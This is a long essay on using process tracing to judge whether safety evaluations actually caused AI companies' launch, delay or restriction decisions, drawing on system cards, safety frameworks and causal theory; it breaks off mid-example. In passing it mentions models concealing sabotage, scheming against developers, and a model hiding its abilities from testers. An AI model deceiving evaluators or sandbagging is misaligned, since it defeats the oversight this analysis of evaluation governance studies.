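# Process tracing: how to tell whether evaluations caused an AI launch decision

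## Launch decisions, safety testing and the method of process tracing

Process tracing is a method, developed in political science, for finding the cause of a single event from evidence in that event's own history. Political scientists have used it to ask why the Cold War ended peacefully and why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after the Second World War. The method also suits a company's decision to release a powerful AI model, where the question is whether the safety testing done beforehand had any influence on the decision.

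A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A release decision is the developer's choice of whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment decisions similarly, and lists the variety of possible release strategies as one reason they are hard. In a general release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, perhaps starting with hired testers and trusted partners. In a restricted release, only chosen users get access. A developer can also delay a launch, or withhold the model from outsiders while its own staff continue to use it.

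A single launch can combine these forms. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went at first to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, while Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, went on general sale. "Launched or not" is therefore too coarse a description of the outcome, because a test result that doesn't stop a launch might still determine who gets the model.

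### From training run to sign-off

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers in this industry body usually test their models. During training, they run quick automated benchmarks and watch for unusual jumps in ability. If the new model looks like a small step up from one they have already judged safe, comparing the two may be enough, which takes days. If the model is closer to a dangerous level of ability, they test particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to serious harm, such as the laboratory technique needed to make a biological weapon. These tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks once the testers have the candidate model, and longer if they find something worrying. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish. If early results are reassuring, some developers begin limited deployments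 before testing is finished.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a similar path. The company tests several snapshots of a model during training, then makes its final judgement on the version it intends to release, taking the trend across snapshots into account. For models that do not push the frontier, it may skip expensive studies, reasoning that they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is sensible, but it also means that the company sometimes has a fair idea of what it will conclude before testing is over.

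Most frontier developers keep their testers separate from the team that builds the model, and some also separate the testers from the people who make the final launch decision. The Frontier Model Forum describes those decision-makers as having authority over go/no-go decisions and the standing to balance competing priorities within the organisation. Under Amazon's written policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the testing team reports any result above a danger threshold to the senior vice president for the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the protective measures and review the safeguard tests as part of a go/no-go decision. Such an arrangement provides a way for test results to reach the people in charge, but it does not determine how much weight they give those results when they are also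 considering a competitor's launch or a promised date.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, testers might put it in an isolated software environment and see whether it can find an unknown flaw and build a working attack without human help. A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can do. Anthropic, for example, runs an automated audit that looks for deception and for cooperation with a user's misuse. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections work, for example by sending the model harmful requests and counting how often it responds harmlessly.

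The same task can test both a model's capability and its safeguards, and a developer could base a release decision on either result. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign. A version without safeguards remained well below the skill needed to run such a campaign alone, and the finished version refused the task.

None of these tests is very reliable yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says the science of capability and propensity testing is at an early stage, and concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Whether a system is safe therefore remains a matter of judgement even when tests find no problem, and a company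 that wants to launch has a reason to judge that it is safe.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking test results or risk levels to required safeguards or restrictions. Typically the company defines a dangerous level of capability in advance, tests for it, and commits to particular protections if a model reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. All twelve frameworks included safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Frameworks are no longer wholly voluntary in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier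 developers to publish one and comply with it.

On paper, a framework is a causal mechanism in which a test result triggers a rule and the rule determines an action. In practice, the company that sets the threshold usually also runs the test and interprets the outcome, and thresholds leave a lot to interpretation. Anthropic concedes that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses its threshold for helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It treats Opus 5 as having crossed that threshold, as it did with earlier models, and applies the matching protections. The company adds that determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less where such protections are already in place. This is reasonable risk management, but it makes it harder to tell what caused the release, because the same model could have been released with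 the same protections across a wide range of test results.

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and release. The one for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. It covers the model's weapons-related and hacking abilities, its responses to harmful requests, its resistance to attackers who plant instructions in the material it reads, and signs of deception, along with ordinary benchmarks in coding and mathematics. Anthropic publishes a card with each release and, on a separate schedule, a risk report on all its models together. Anthropic has already made its launch decision when it publishes a card, and uses the card to explain that decision.

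### Why the public record settles so little

Suppose a company tests a model, finds nothing alarming, launches it and announces that the tests supported the launch. One would expect the same record whether a bad result would have stopped the launch or executives had fixed the date months earlier and meant to keep to it regardless.

Real announcements have this ambiguity. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Claude Opus 4.5 "informed by the testing described here", and used the same words for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, it also reported increases in a few kinds of misbehaviour, including the ability to conceal sabotage, and judged that none had reached a level that affected its deployment assessment. That judgement may well be right, but Anthropic did not specify in that statement what level would have affected the assessment.

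Closer access does not always reveal whether an evaluation influenced a launch. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that Google DeepMind had written about whether its models could scheme against their developers. DeepMind's framework allowed external deployment only after an acceptable assessment, and the company cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or whether it was research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that other priorities may override accurate test results.

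Comparing many launches to see whether bad results go with delays does not reveal much, because there are few launches to compare and most of those on record look alike. Developers publish system cards with releases, so a model that a company shelved after a bad result without announcing it may never enter the data. Between launches, the model gets stronger, the tests get harder, the company revises its framework and competitors release their own products, so no comparison can isolate the effect of the test result. Pooling companies adds further differences. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks where most others do not, so a "pass" at one company may mean something else at another.

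Political scientists have long had the same problem studying wars and revolutions. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, argues that comparisons of a few matched cases have great value, but that their causal claims urgently need support from evidence within each case. Better statistics would still address the causes of a type of event, which Dowding, in *Process Tracing*, distinguishes from the causes of one instance. For example, it could be true that bad results tend to delay launches, even if a particular delay came from a shortage of computing capacity.

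### Inference from within one case

Process tracing studies a single case. Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, define it as the use of evidence about processes and sequences within a case to develop or test hypotheses about what caused the outcome. They repeat an example that Bennett had used earlier with Alexander George, in which fifty dominoes lie flat on a table. The first domino may have knocked down the rest in turn, or somebody may have bumped the table. Either could leave the dominoes flat, so the investigator asks whether anyone heard them fall one after another and looks at how they lie. For a launch, the investigator looks for steps between a test result and a decision, such as a report to executives, a meeting, a changed date or a new safeguard. A trace is an observable fact that a decision process leaves behind.

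Bennett and Checkel find similar practices as far back as Thucydides. The name "process tracing" comes from cognitive psychology, where in the late 1960s or early 1970s it meant studying the intermediate steps in a person's thinking. George, a political scientist at Stanford, borrowed it in 1979 for explaining historical cases. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) contributed a set of tests, including the hoop test and the smoking gun, for how much a piece of evidence can prove. George and Bennett developed the method at length in a 2005 book, and Collier recast the tests for teaching in 2011, using a Sherlock Holmes story as his running example.

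Van Evera also gives a procedure for explaining a specific event that applies fairly easily to launches. The investigator first asks whether the supposed cause produces such effects in general, which here means whether test results ever change releases. The investigator then asks whether the cause was present in this case. For a launch, a relevant result must have existed before the decision. The cause may also need certain conditions to work. In a launch, the people deciding must have seen the result and had the power to act on it.

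The last step is to look for the intermediate events. Van Evera's example is the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. If it killed them partly by setting off forest fires that darkened the sky, sediment of that age should contain soot all over the world, and it does. Van Evera insists on this step because most laws in social science hold only some of the time, so a cause can be present and still have had no effect in a given case. A company may have a framework, a worrying test result and an attentive board, and still postpone its launch for some other reason.

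Bennett and Checkel want researchers to work out each explanation's predictions in advance and to be equally tough on all the explanations. Researchers are tempted to focus on the one they favor, which Dowding calls the honest detective's problem. Once the police have a prime suspect, it is efficient to look for evidence that would convict that suspect, but they become less likely to discover evidence against anyone else. Collier advises starting with a good narrative or a timeline, and only then asking which causal claims the events could support or undermine.

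The researcher also has to ask who supplied the evidence, and why. This is a serious concern with AI companies because they write the system cards, brief the journalists and choose what else to publish. Bennett and Checkel warn that documents, press coverage and interviews can look like independent sources when they all go back to a few people with an interest in one explanation. More evidence of this kind then makes the researcher more confident without making the explanation more likely to be true. Sometimes the evidence fits two incompatible explanations equally well, and the researcher has to leave the question open.

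Wang (2026), following earlier work by Runhardt, raises a more basic difficulty. The claim that a test result caused a decision seems to be about what would have happened if the result had been different, and it is not obvious how observations from the one actual case can be evidence for or against it. Van Evera accepts that counterfactual statements can clarify an explanation, but denies that they are data. Support for the causal claim has to come from the actual record, such as a rule the company wrote before the test that committed it to hold the model back if the result was bad.

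## What it means for an evaluation to have been decisive

An evaluation was decisive if a different result would have changed the company's decision about whether to release the model, when, to whom or with what safeguards. If the company would have made the same decision whatever the result, the testing only ratified it.

This definition applies the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis developed in 1973. On this theory, a cause makes the outcome different from what would have happened without that cause. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so researchers must infer the difference rather than measure it, as the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs note in *Causal Models*, a chapter of *Integrated Inferences* (2023).

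### Which alternative to imagine

To judge whether an evaluation was decisive, an investigator imagines the same model and the same executives in the same week, but with a different test report. The testers might have given the model poor tools, for example, and missed what it could do. If the executives would still have restricted the model because staff had already watched it break into software, their decision depended on the model's ability rather than on the evaluation. The investigator doesn't imagine a weaker model, because the company's engineers would also have seen less impressive work from it, and the launch might have changed for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis excludes this kind of reasoning by holding history fixed until just before an event and then changing only the event.

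The investigator also has to specify what the evaluation report would have contained instead. Courts face this problem when they ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they know they must remove the act, but often don't know what to put in its place. An investigator could replace an alarming result with a clean one, an inconclusive one or a slightly less alarming one, and executives might respond differently to each. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's remedy is to state the alternatives to both the cause and the effect in the causal claim. For example, an investigator might claim that a model's ability to build attacks alone, rather than only with expert help, led the company to release it to forty partners rather than to everyone.

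### How finely to describe the outcome

Lewis revised his theory in 2000 so that it covered whether, when and how an event occurs. One objection to the revision uses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affected when the forest burned, but most people would say it caused the delay, not the fire. Similarly, if a bad result moved a launch from May to June, the evaluation caused the delay, and a record that shows only that the company launched the model will not show this delay.

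Recording only whether a model launched can also hide an evaluation's effect on safeguards and access. Suppose a test result had determined which biology and cybersecurity tasks Anthropic blocked in Claude Fable 5, the public version of its June 2026 model. Someone who recorded the outcome only as "launched" would wrongly conclude that the test had no effect.

The outcome should not be described too finely. Some lawyers have proposed asking whether a harm would have occurred exactly where, when and how it did, and the standard objection is that almost everything then becomes a cause of everything else. By that test, an evaluation could count as decisive because its long report moved an announcement from morning to afternoon. It seems best to decide before looking at the evidence how large a change counts, such as a week's delay or a change in which customers get access, though any cut-off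 is partly arbitrary.

### Four causal types

Humphreys and Jacobs sort cases by what the outcome would be with and without a possible cause. Their example is a patient who may or may not receive a drug. Here the possible cause, X, is an alarming result, and the outcome, Y, is a restricted launch. A "clean" result is one that isn't alarming.

| Type | Launch after a clean result | Launch after an alarming result |
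| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficial | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| Destined | Restricted | Restricted |
| Chronic | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Adverse | Restricted | Unrestricted |

The names fit medical treatment better than launch decisions, and "beneficial" does not mean that the restriction was a good idea. The evaluation was decisive in a beneficial case, whichever result came in, and it was ratification in destined and chronic cases. Adverse cases should be rare, but one could arise if testers saw a suspiciously good result, concluded that the model was hiding its abilities, and restricted it. The evaluation would be decisive in that case too.

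The investigator sees only one result and one launch, which leaves two possible types.

| | Restricted launch | Unrestricted launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alarming result** | The result made the difference (beneficial), or the company would have restricted the model anyway (destined) | The company would have launched without restrictions anyway (chronic), or the alarm led it to drop a restriction (adverse) |
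| **Clean result** | The company would have restricted the model anyway (destined), or the clean result led it to do so (adverse) | The result made the difference (beneficial), or the company would have launched regardless (chronic) |

If adverse cases are rare enough to ignore, a company that launches a model without restrictions after an alarming result, or restricts one after a clean result, has shown that the result was not decisive. In most launches of interest, however, the decision matches the result, which doesn't settle whether the result was decisive.

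A restricted launch after an alarming result does not prove that the result caused the restriction. Humphreys and Jacobs (2023) make a similar point in *Causal Queries* when they note that knowing a poison would make you sick does not establish that you are sick because of it. Likewise, a company may be prepared to restrict models after bad results and still have restricted this one for another reason.

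A clean result followed by an unrestricted launch was decisive if a bad result would have stopped the launch. The test's effect is easy to miss in such cases because nothing visibly changed.

The two cells can leave different amounts of doubt. Suppose that an investigator, before learning the result, gives a company five chances in ten of being a beneficial case, four of being chronic and one of being destined, and that the type doesn't affect which result the testers get. After an alarming result and a restricted launch, only the beneficial and destined types remain possible, so the chance that the result was decisive is five in six. After a clean result and an unrestricted launch, only the beneficial and chronic types remain, so the chance is five in nine. These numbers are invented, but I expect the second case to leave more doubt for most companies, since a company that sells models is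 more likely to be set on launching one than on restricting it. To reduce the doubt in either case, the investigator needs clues that are more probable under one remaining type than the other, such as those Humphreys and Jacobs use to ask whether an economic crisis brought down a regime.

### The effect of the result and the effect of testing

Whether an evaluation caused a launch decision depends on the alternative it is compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was to leave the shop with nothing, but not if the alternative was to pay for the cake. Similarly, comparing an alarming result with a clean one gives the effect of the result, while comparing a launch that had a test with one that had none gives the effect of testing.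 These two effects can differ a great deal.

Testing takes time, so it can delay a release even when it finds no problems. Anthropic held an early version of Claude Mythos Preview back from widespread internal use for a 24-hour review, which the model passed. The decision to hold a review caused the delay, regardless of the result.

A developer may also change a model because it expects a test. For example, a company might know that its next model will be tested on whether it can help build biological weapons. Months beforehand, staff remove virology papers from the training data, perhaps because a high score would look embarrassing in the system card. The model scores low, as the company hoped, and launches on the date executives would have kept to anyway. By the definition above this is ratification, even though the public would have received a model that knew more about viruses if there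 had been no testing programme.

Cancelling this test on the morning it was due would have changed nothing, because the papers were already gone. To find the effect of anticipation, the investigator has to imagine a company that never planned to test. This is much harder to do confidently, because such a company would probably differ in many other ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows some sign of anticipation, because it commits the company to preparing safeguards for when a model crosses a danger threshold. If the safeguards are ready early, an alarming result may not change the launch date. But a company that simply expected its models to get stronger might prepare in the same way, so the commitment is weak evidence that testing changed anything.

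The effect of testing also depends on what the company does by default. A company can't launch without testing if it follows a rule like Google DeepMind's, which required an acceptable assessment before external deployment. A company with no such rule would release the model after a clean result, but it would also release it with no test at all. A clean result could still be decisive there if an alarming one would have stopped the launch.

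### When two causes would each have been enough

An evaluation can be decisive without being the only cause. If two of three executives vote to delay a launch and the majority wins, each of those two votes is decisive, because the launch would have gone ahead if either executive had voted the other way. Similarly, if a company would launch despite a worrying evaluation result alone or a server shortage alone, but postpones because it has both, each problem is decisive.

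The definition gives a questionable answer when a launch has two problems and either alone would have delayed it. Suppose that a company plans to launch on 2 March. In late February its testers find that the model can build working attacks on common software, and in the same week the executives learn that they don't have enough servers for paying customers. They would postpone for either reason alone. Removing one problem would therefore still leave the other to delay the launch, so neither was decisive for whether it was delayed, although the model would have launched on time if both had been absent. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The usual legal example is two fires that join and burn down a house, each large enough to have done so alone. Courts find it absurd to say that neither fire caused the damage, though Lewis thought such cases too unclear to test a theory of causation.

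Describing the outcome more exactly often helps to resolve overdetermination. Suppose the servers would arrive on 23 March, but the company needs until 13 April to build safeguards against the attacks, and the model launches on 13 April. With a clean result, the model would have launched on 23 March, so the evaluation was decisive for the last three weeks of the delay. If the servers and the safeguards would both have been ready on 13 April, the delay is still overdetermined.

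Legal theorists have proposed other definitions for such cases, the best known of which is the NESS test. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. The alarming result, together with executives who had read it and would act on it, was sufficient for a delay, and the set would not have been sufficient without the result. The result therefore contributed to the delay, and by the same reasoning so did the shortage. If the executives had postponed the launch because of the result before anyone noticed the shortage, only the result would count as a cause.

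The but-for definition is the right one for asking whether the testers' findings changed which model the public got, or when. A contributing-cause definition is better for asking whether the findings were one of the causes of the decision, which matters for predicting what the company will do next time, when it may have plenty of servers. But the contributing-cause definition is also much easier to abuse. A company that had to wait for servers anyway has good reason to mention safety testing in its announcement, and the looser legal test of a "substantial factor" would give outsiders little basis for objecting. To show that a result contributed, the investigator still needs evidence that it would have been enough to produce the decision without the server shortage, which is another counterfactual. "Decisive" is therefore best kept for the but-for sense.

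### Thresholds and discretion

A result can be decisive because it triggered a written rule, or because it changed the minds of people who were free to decide either way. OpenAI, for example, has a written rule requiring safeguards for any model that reaches its "High" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that threshold if it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Such a rule makes it easier to assess what would have happened with a different result, because the company wrote down beforehand what each result would require. The rule also narrows the claim that the result was decisive, because a score far above the threshold has the same effect under the rule as one just above it, while a score just below it might have changed the whole release.

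Even so, such a rule leaves a good deal of discretion. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The investigator still needs evidence that leadership followed the rule in the specific case.

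Anthropic says it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the hacking ability it found in testing, but that its safety framework did not require the restriction. If that is accurate, the findings informed a discretionary judgement. They could still have been as decisive as a crossed threshold, but no rule determined what the company would have done after a milder result, so outsiders have to infer this from what the executives knew and did.

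Even the executives may not know what they would have decided without the evaluation. An alarming result might raise the chance of a restriction from one in ten to eight in ten without making it certain. Lewis would still count the result as a cause of the restriction if the chance would have been much lower without it. Humphreys and Jacobs instead assume that each case has a definite answer about whether the result made the difference, but that the investigator doesn't know it. In practice, both approaches lead to the claim that the company would probably have decided differently without the result, and a stronger claim seems hard to justify for discretionary decisions.

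A result that crosses a threshold does not prove that the evaluation was decisive. If executives had already decided on a restricted release, for instance because they could serve only a few customers, the result may have triggered a rule that required what they were going to do anyway.

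## Rival explanations for delaying, restricting or launching a model

Suppose a company's testers report that a model can break into well-defended software, and three days later the company announces a six-week delay. Suppose the company had also just learned that a shipment of chips would arrive six weeks late. The timing of the announcement fits either cause, but the late shipment better explains why the delay is six weeks long.

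A trace supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) argue in *Understanding Bayesianism* that a researcher can't ask whether evidence supports a hypothesis before naming a rival to it. The same trace can strengthen an explanation against one rival and weaken it against another. For example, a company is more likely to release a model only to security firms if tests showed alarming hacking ability than if the company was short of servers. But that release would be more likely still if officials had asked the company to give security firms a head start, so it favours that explanation over the test results.

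Rival explanations need careful wording. "Commercial pressure mattered" is too vague, because almost any record would fit it. Bennett and colleagues want each hypothesis to describe how the cause worked, in enough detail that a researcher can imagine a world where it is true and judge what evidence would turn up there. A better version would be "The company had servers for only a tenth of its expected customers, and with enough servers it would have released the model to everyone, whatever the testers found." If this were true, we would expect the company to limit usage even for harmless tasks, and to release the model more widely soon after new servers arrived.

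Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, advise researchers to reject a rival explanation if its proposed cause was absent at the time. For instance, if a company had idle servers, a server shortage was not why it held back a model.

### Explanations for a delay or restriction

A company may restrict a model because it has **too little computing capacity**. If so, access should go to whoever pays most, and should widen when hardware arrives even if the safeguards stay the same. A worrying test result would instead give the company a reason to choose users it trusts. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had run out of GPUs, the chips that run the models. Subscribers to the $200-a-month plan got the model first, and those on the $20 plan waited until OpenAI added more chips the following week.

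**Cost of serving.** A company can have enough chips and still lose money on every request. It would then probably charge a high price or replace the model with a cheaper one of similar quality. Neither step does much to stop a well-funded attacker. OpenAI charged developers thirty times as much for text sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to GPT-4o. Within two months, it announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service and recommended GPT-4.1 as a cheaper replacement.

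**A competitor's launch date.** If a competitor's launch explains the timing, the developer's own date should move when the competitor's plans change, without a new test result to account for the move. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and one day before Microsoft presented its own chatbot. The New York Times had already reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Without such a report, close timing is weak evidence, because launches now cluster. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, counted announcements from three other leading developers in the same week.

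**Disappointing product quality.** If poor quality explains the decision, the record should show weak results on ordinary benchmarks and staff working to make the model more useful rather than safer. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. More training alone doesn't establish this explanation, since a company might also retrain a model that deceived its testers, so the investigator has to find out which scores the staff were trying to raise.

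If **legal or regulatory exposure** caused a restriction, the restriction should follow a legal border. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. That September, the licence for Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU from the versions that could read images, but not from the text-only ones. A model that helps people build weapons is about as dangerous inside the EU as outside it, so we would not expect this pattern if a dangerous test result had caused the restriction.

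**Government pressure.** Officials can influence a launch without passing a law. The distinctive evidence is contact with officials before the decision and changes that serve the government's aims but don't address anything the testers found. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems with the Huawei chips had delayed the launch. A safety result would not explain the change of supplier.

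**Reaction to a public incident.** A company reacting to a public incident acts once the fault becomes news, even if its staff found it earlier, and usually changes only the behaviour people are complaining about. Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people in February 2024, after users shared historically inaccurate pictures, including some of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers. The rest of the chatbot stayed available. If an investigator learned that testers had reported such a fault weeks before a pause like this one, the delay would suggest that the incident caused the pause, rather than the evaluation.

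**Publicity.** A company might restrict a model to make it seem powerful, or time a release to get attention. OpenAI clearly timed releases for attention in December 2024, when it announced something new on twelve consecutive working days, including the full version of its o1 model and the video generator Sora. Test results are unlikely to have arrived on that schedule. It is much harder to show that a company restricted a model for publicity. Critics accused OpenAI of this in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months, citing possible misuse. A company seeking publicity would lift the restriction once attention faded, without new safeguards or new evidence about the danger. OpenAI did publish studies of misuse as it released larger versions, which fits its stated reason somewhat better, though a company seeking publicity could have published them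 too.

### Explanations for a launch that went ahead

When a launch follows a clean result, the main rivals all imply that the company would have launched after a bad one too.

One rival explanation is that executives had already fixed the launch date and would have kept to it whatever the tests showed. If so, we would expect the company to shorten its testing rather than delay the launch. According to a Washington Post report of July 2024, OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch that May, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. The invitations are more probable if the date was fixed than if it depended on the tests, but OpenAI could still have cancelled the party, so they don't prove that it would have ignored a terrible result.

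A commercial commitment is harder to cancel because another company depends on it. If such a commitment drove a launch, an investigator would expect to find a contract or joint announcement that predates the tests, and a launch date that suits the partner. When Samsung began selling its Galaxy S24 phones in January 2024, some of the phones' writing and photo-editing features ran on Google's Gemini Pro and Imagen 2 models, so Samsung's sales calendar determined when its customers got those features. Before concluding that a commitment made testing irrelevant, the investigator would also want to know whether the contract let the developer withdraw or substitute an older model.

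The remaining rival explanation is that no plausible result would have crossed the threshold. If a stronger model from the same company has already scored far below the danger level, executives can be fairly sure of the next result before testing. In that case, the record should show a large margin in earlier results and a short or missing round of tests for the new model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. A launch like this may still depend on the tests of the earlier model.

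### Explanations that can both be true

More than one of these rival explanations may be right. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, the political scientist Sherry Zaks (2017) objects that process tracers had clear guidance only for mutually exclusive explanations, which she considers exceedingly rare in social science. She distinguishes four relations between explanations. Collier endorsed them in a 2019 note to his own article, which had dealt only with mutually exclusive explanations.

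| Relation | Meaning | Launch example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutually exclusive | If one is true, the other is false | Executives chose the date after reading the test report, or they chose it beforehand and never reconsidered |
| Coincident | Both operate, independently of each other | A hacking result leads the company to block some requests everywhere, while privacy law keeps the model out of Europe |
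| Congruent | The causes work together to produce the outcome | After an alarming result the company must screen every request for misuse, and it has enough servers to do so for only a few customers |
| Inclusive | One explanation extends the other | An alarming result caused the delay; or, more fully, it did so because launching would have broken a law requiring the company to follow its framework |

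Bennett and colleagues accept that causes can combine, but reject the special probability rules that Zaks proposed for such cases. Under one of her rules, the chance that a clue is missing when two congruent hypotheses are both true is the product of the chances that it is missing under each. They show that this rule fails for inclusive hypotheses, where one contains the other. Suppose the clue is an email from the company's lawyers. The chance that it is missing is 50% if the result caused the delay, and 20% if the result caused the delay by creating a legal problem. Multiplying gives 10% when both hypotheses are true. But the second hypothesis already includes the first, so both are true whenever the second is, and the correct figure is 20%.

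Their own solution is to keep the ordinary rules and reword the hypotheses so that only one can be true, even if several mention the same causes. They recommend starting with single causes and adding combinations only if the evidence seems to require them. For a company that restricted a model when it had both an alarming result and too few servers, the hypotheses might be as follows. The last two columns show what each hypothesis predicts if the company solves one problem but not the other.

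| Why the company restricted the model | More servers arrive first | Safeguards are ready first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The result alone | No change | General release |
| The shortage alone | General release | No change |
| Both together; neither would have been enough | General release | General release |
| Either; each would have been enough | No change | No change |
| The result, with the shortage reducing the number of partners | More partners, but no general release | General release |

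These predictions assume that nothing else changes in the meantime. A company may also impose a restriction for one reason and keep it for another, for instance because it has found that exclusive access sells well.

Arguments about AI launches often skip this step and treat safety and computing capacity as mutually exclusive explanations, so any sign of a shortage counts as evidence that the safety concern was insincere. The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview has partly taken this form. *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, published in *Psychological Science*, gives evidence that this mistake is common. In its three experiments, with 443 people in total, people wrongly assumed that evidence supports neither of two competing explanations if both predict it equally well. That assumption is correct only if exactly one of the explanations is true.

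A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious safety concern about a model, and an independent 30% chance that it has a serious shortage of servers. Either problem would certainly lead the company to restrict the model, and there is a 10% chance of a restriction even without them. The overall chance of a restriction is then about 56%. If the company does restrict the model, the chance that it had a serious safety concern rises from 30% to about 54%, and the chance that it had a serious shortage rises by the same amount, so the restriction is evidence for both explanations.

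If the investigator then confirms the shortage, the chance of a serious safety concern falls back to 30%. It falls no lower because the shortage, though it fully explains the restriction, is no evidence that the model was safe. In practice the two problems probably aren't independent. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more expensive to run, so an alarming result may be somewhat more likely when there is a shortage.

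A critic who finds such a shortage can fairly say that the company would have restricted the model anyway, but needs other evidence to claim that the safety concern was a pretext.

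## The four tests and what each can show

Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* describes two properties of a prediction that determine how much a trace can prove. A prediction is certain if the hypothesis could hardly be true if the prediction failed, and unique if no other known explanation makes the same prediction. Both are matters of degree, but rating each as high or low gives four tests.

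In a hoop test, the prediction is certain but not unique. Van Evera gives the example of asking whether a murder suspect was in the state on the day of the crime. A suspect who was elsewhere is innocent, but being in the state proves very little. In a smoking-gun test, the prediction is unique but not certain. A suspect found holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting is almost surely guilty, but a suspect without one may have thrown it away. In a doubly decisive test, the prediction is both certain and unique. For example, security camera footage of bank robbers' faces shows who is guilty and clears everyone else. In a straw-in-the-wind test, the prediction is neither certain nor unique. If Hitler ordered the Holocaust, a written order would probably exist. Historians agree that he gave the order, even though no such document exists. Van Evera concedes that most predictions in political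 science provide only straw-in-the-wind tests.

Andrew Bennett later restated the tests in terms of necessary and sufficient evidence, and Collier adapted his version into a table that adds the effect on rival hypotheses. Passing a test is necessary if failing it rules out the hypothesis, and sufficient if passing it confirms the hypothesis.

| | Passing is not sufficient | Passing is sufficient |
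| --- | --- | --- |
| **Passing is not necessary** | **Straw in the wind.** Pass: the hypothesis gains a little and rivals lose a little. Fail: the reverse. | **Smoking gun.** Pass: confirms the hypothesis and substantially weakens rivals. Fail: somewhat weakens the hypothesis and somewhat strengthens rivals. |
| **Passing is necessary** | **Hoop.** Pass: the hypothesis stays alive and rivals lose some support. Fail: eliminates the hypothesis and somewhat strengthens rivals. | **Doubly decisive.** Pass: confirms the hypothesis and eliminates rivals. Fail: eliminates the hypothesis and substantially strengthens rivals. |

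"Confirms" and "eliminates" describe ideal cases. Bennett and Checkel warn against becoming completely confident in any explanation, because the evidence is always limited and researchers may not have thought of the best explanation yet. Collier also warns against applying the categories rigidly, since two people with different background knowledge may reasonably put the same clue in different ones.

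A test's effect on a rival hypothesis also depends on what the rival is. When a hypothesis fails a hoop test, each rival is usually strengthened only somewhat, because several may remain. But an evaluation was either decisive or merely ratified a decision made for other reasons, so a trace that eliminates one of these possibilities establishes the other. A trace that establishes ratification still doesn't show whether the executives were acting on server costs, a contract or something else.

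### Silver Blaze

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head. Opium in a dish of curried mutton had knocked out the stable boy on guard. The prime suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable for inside information about the race.

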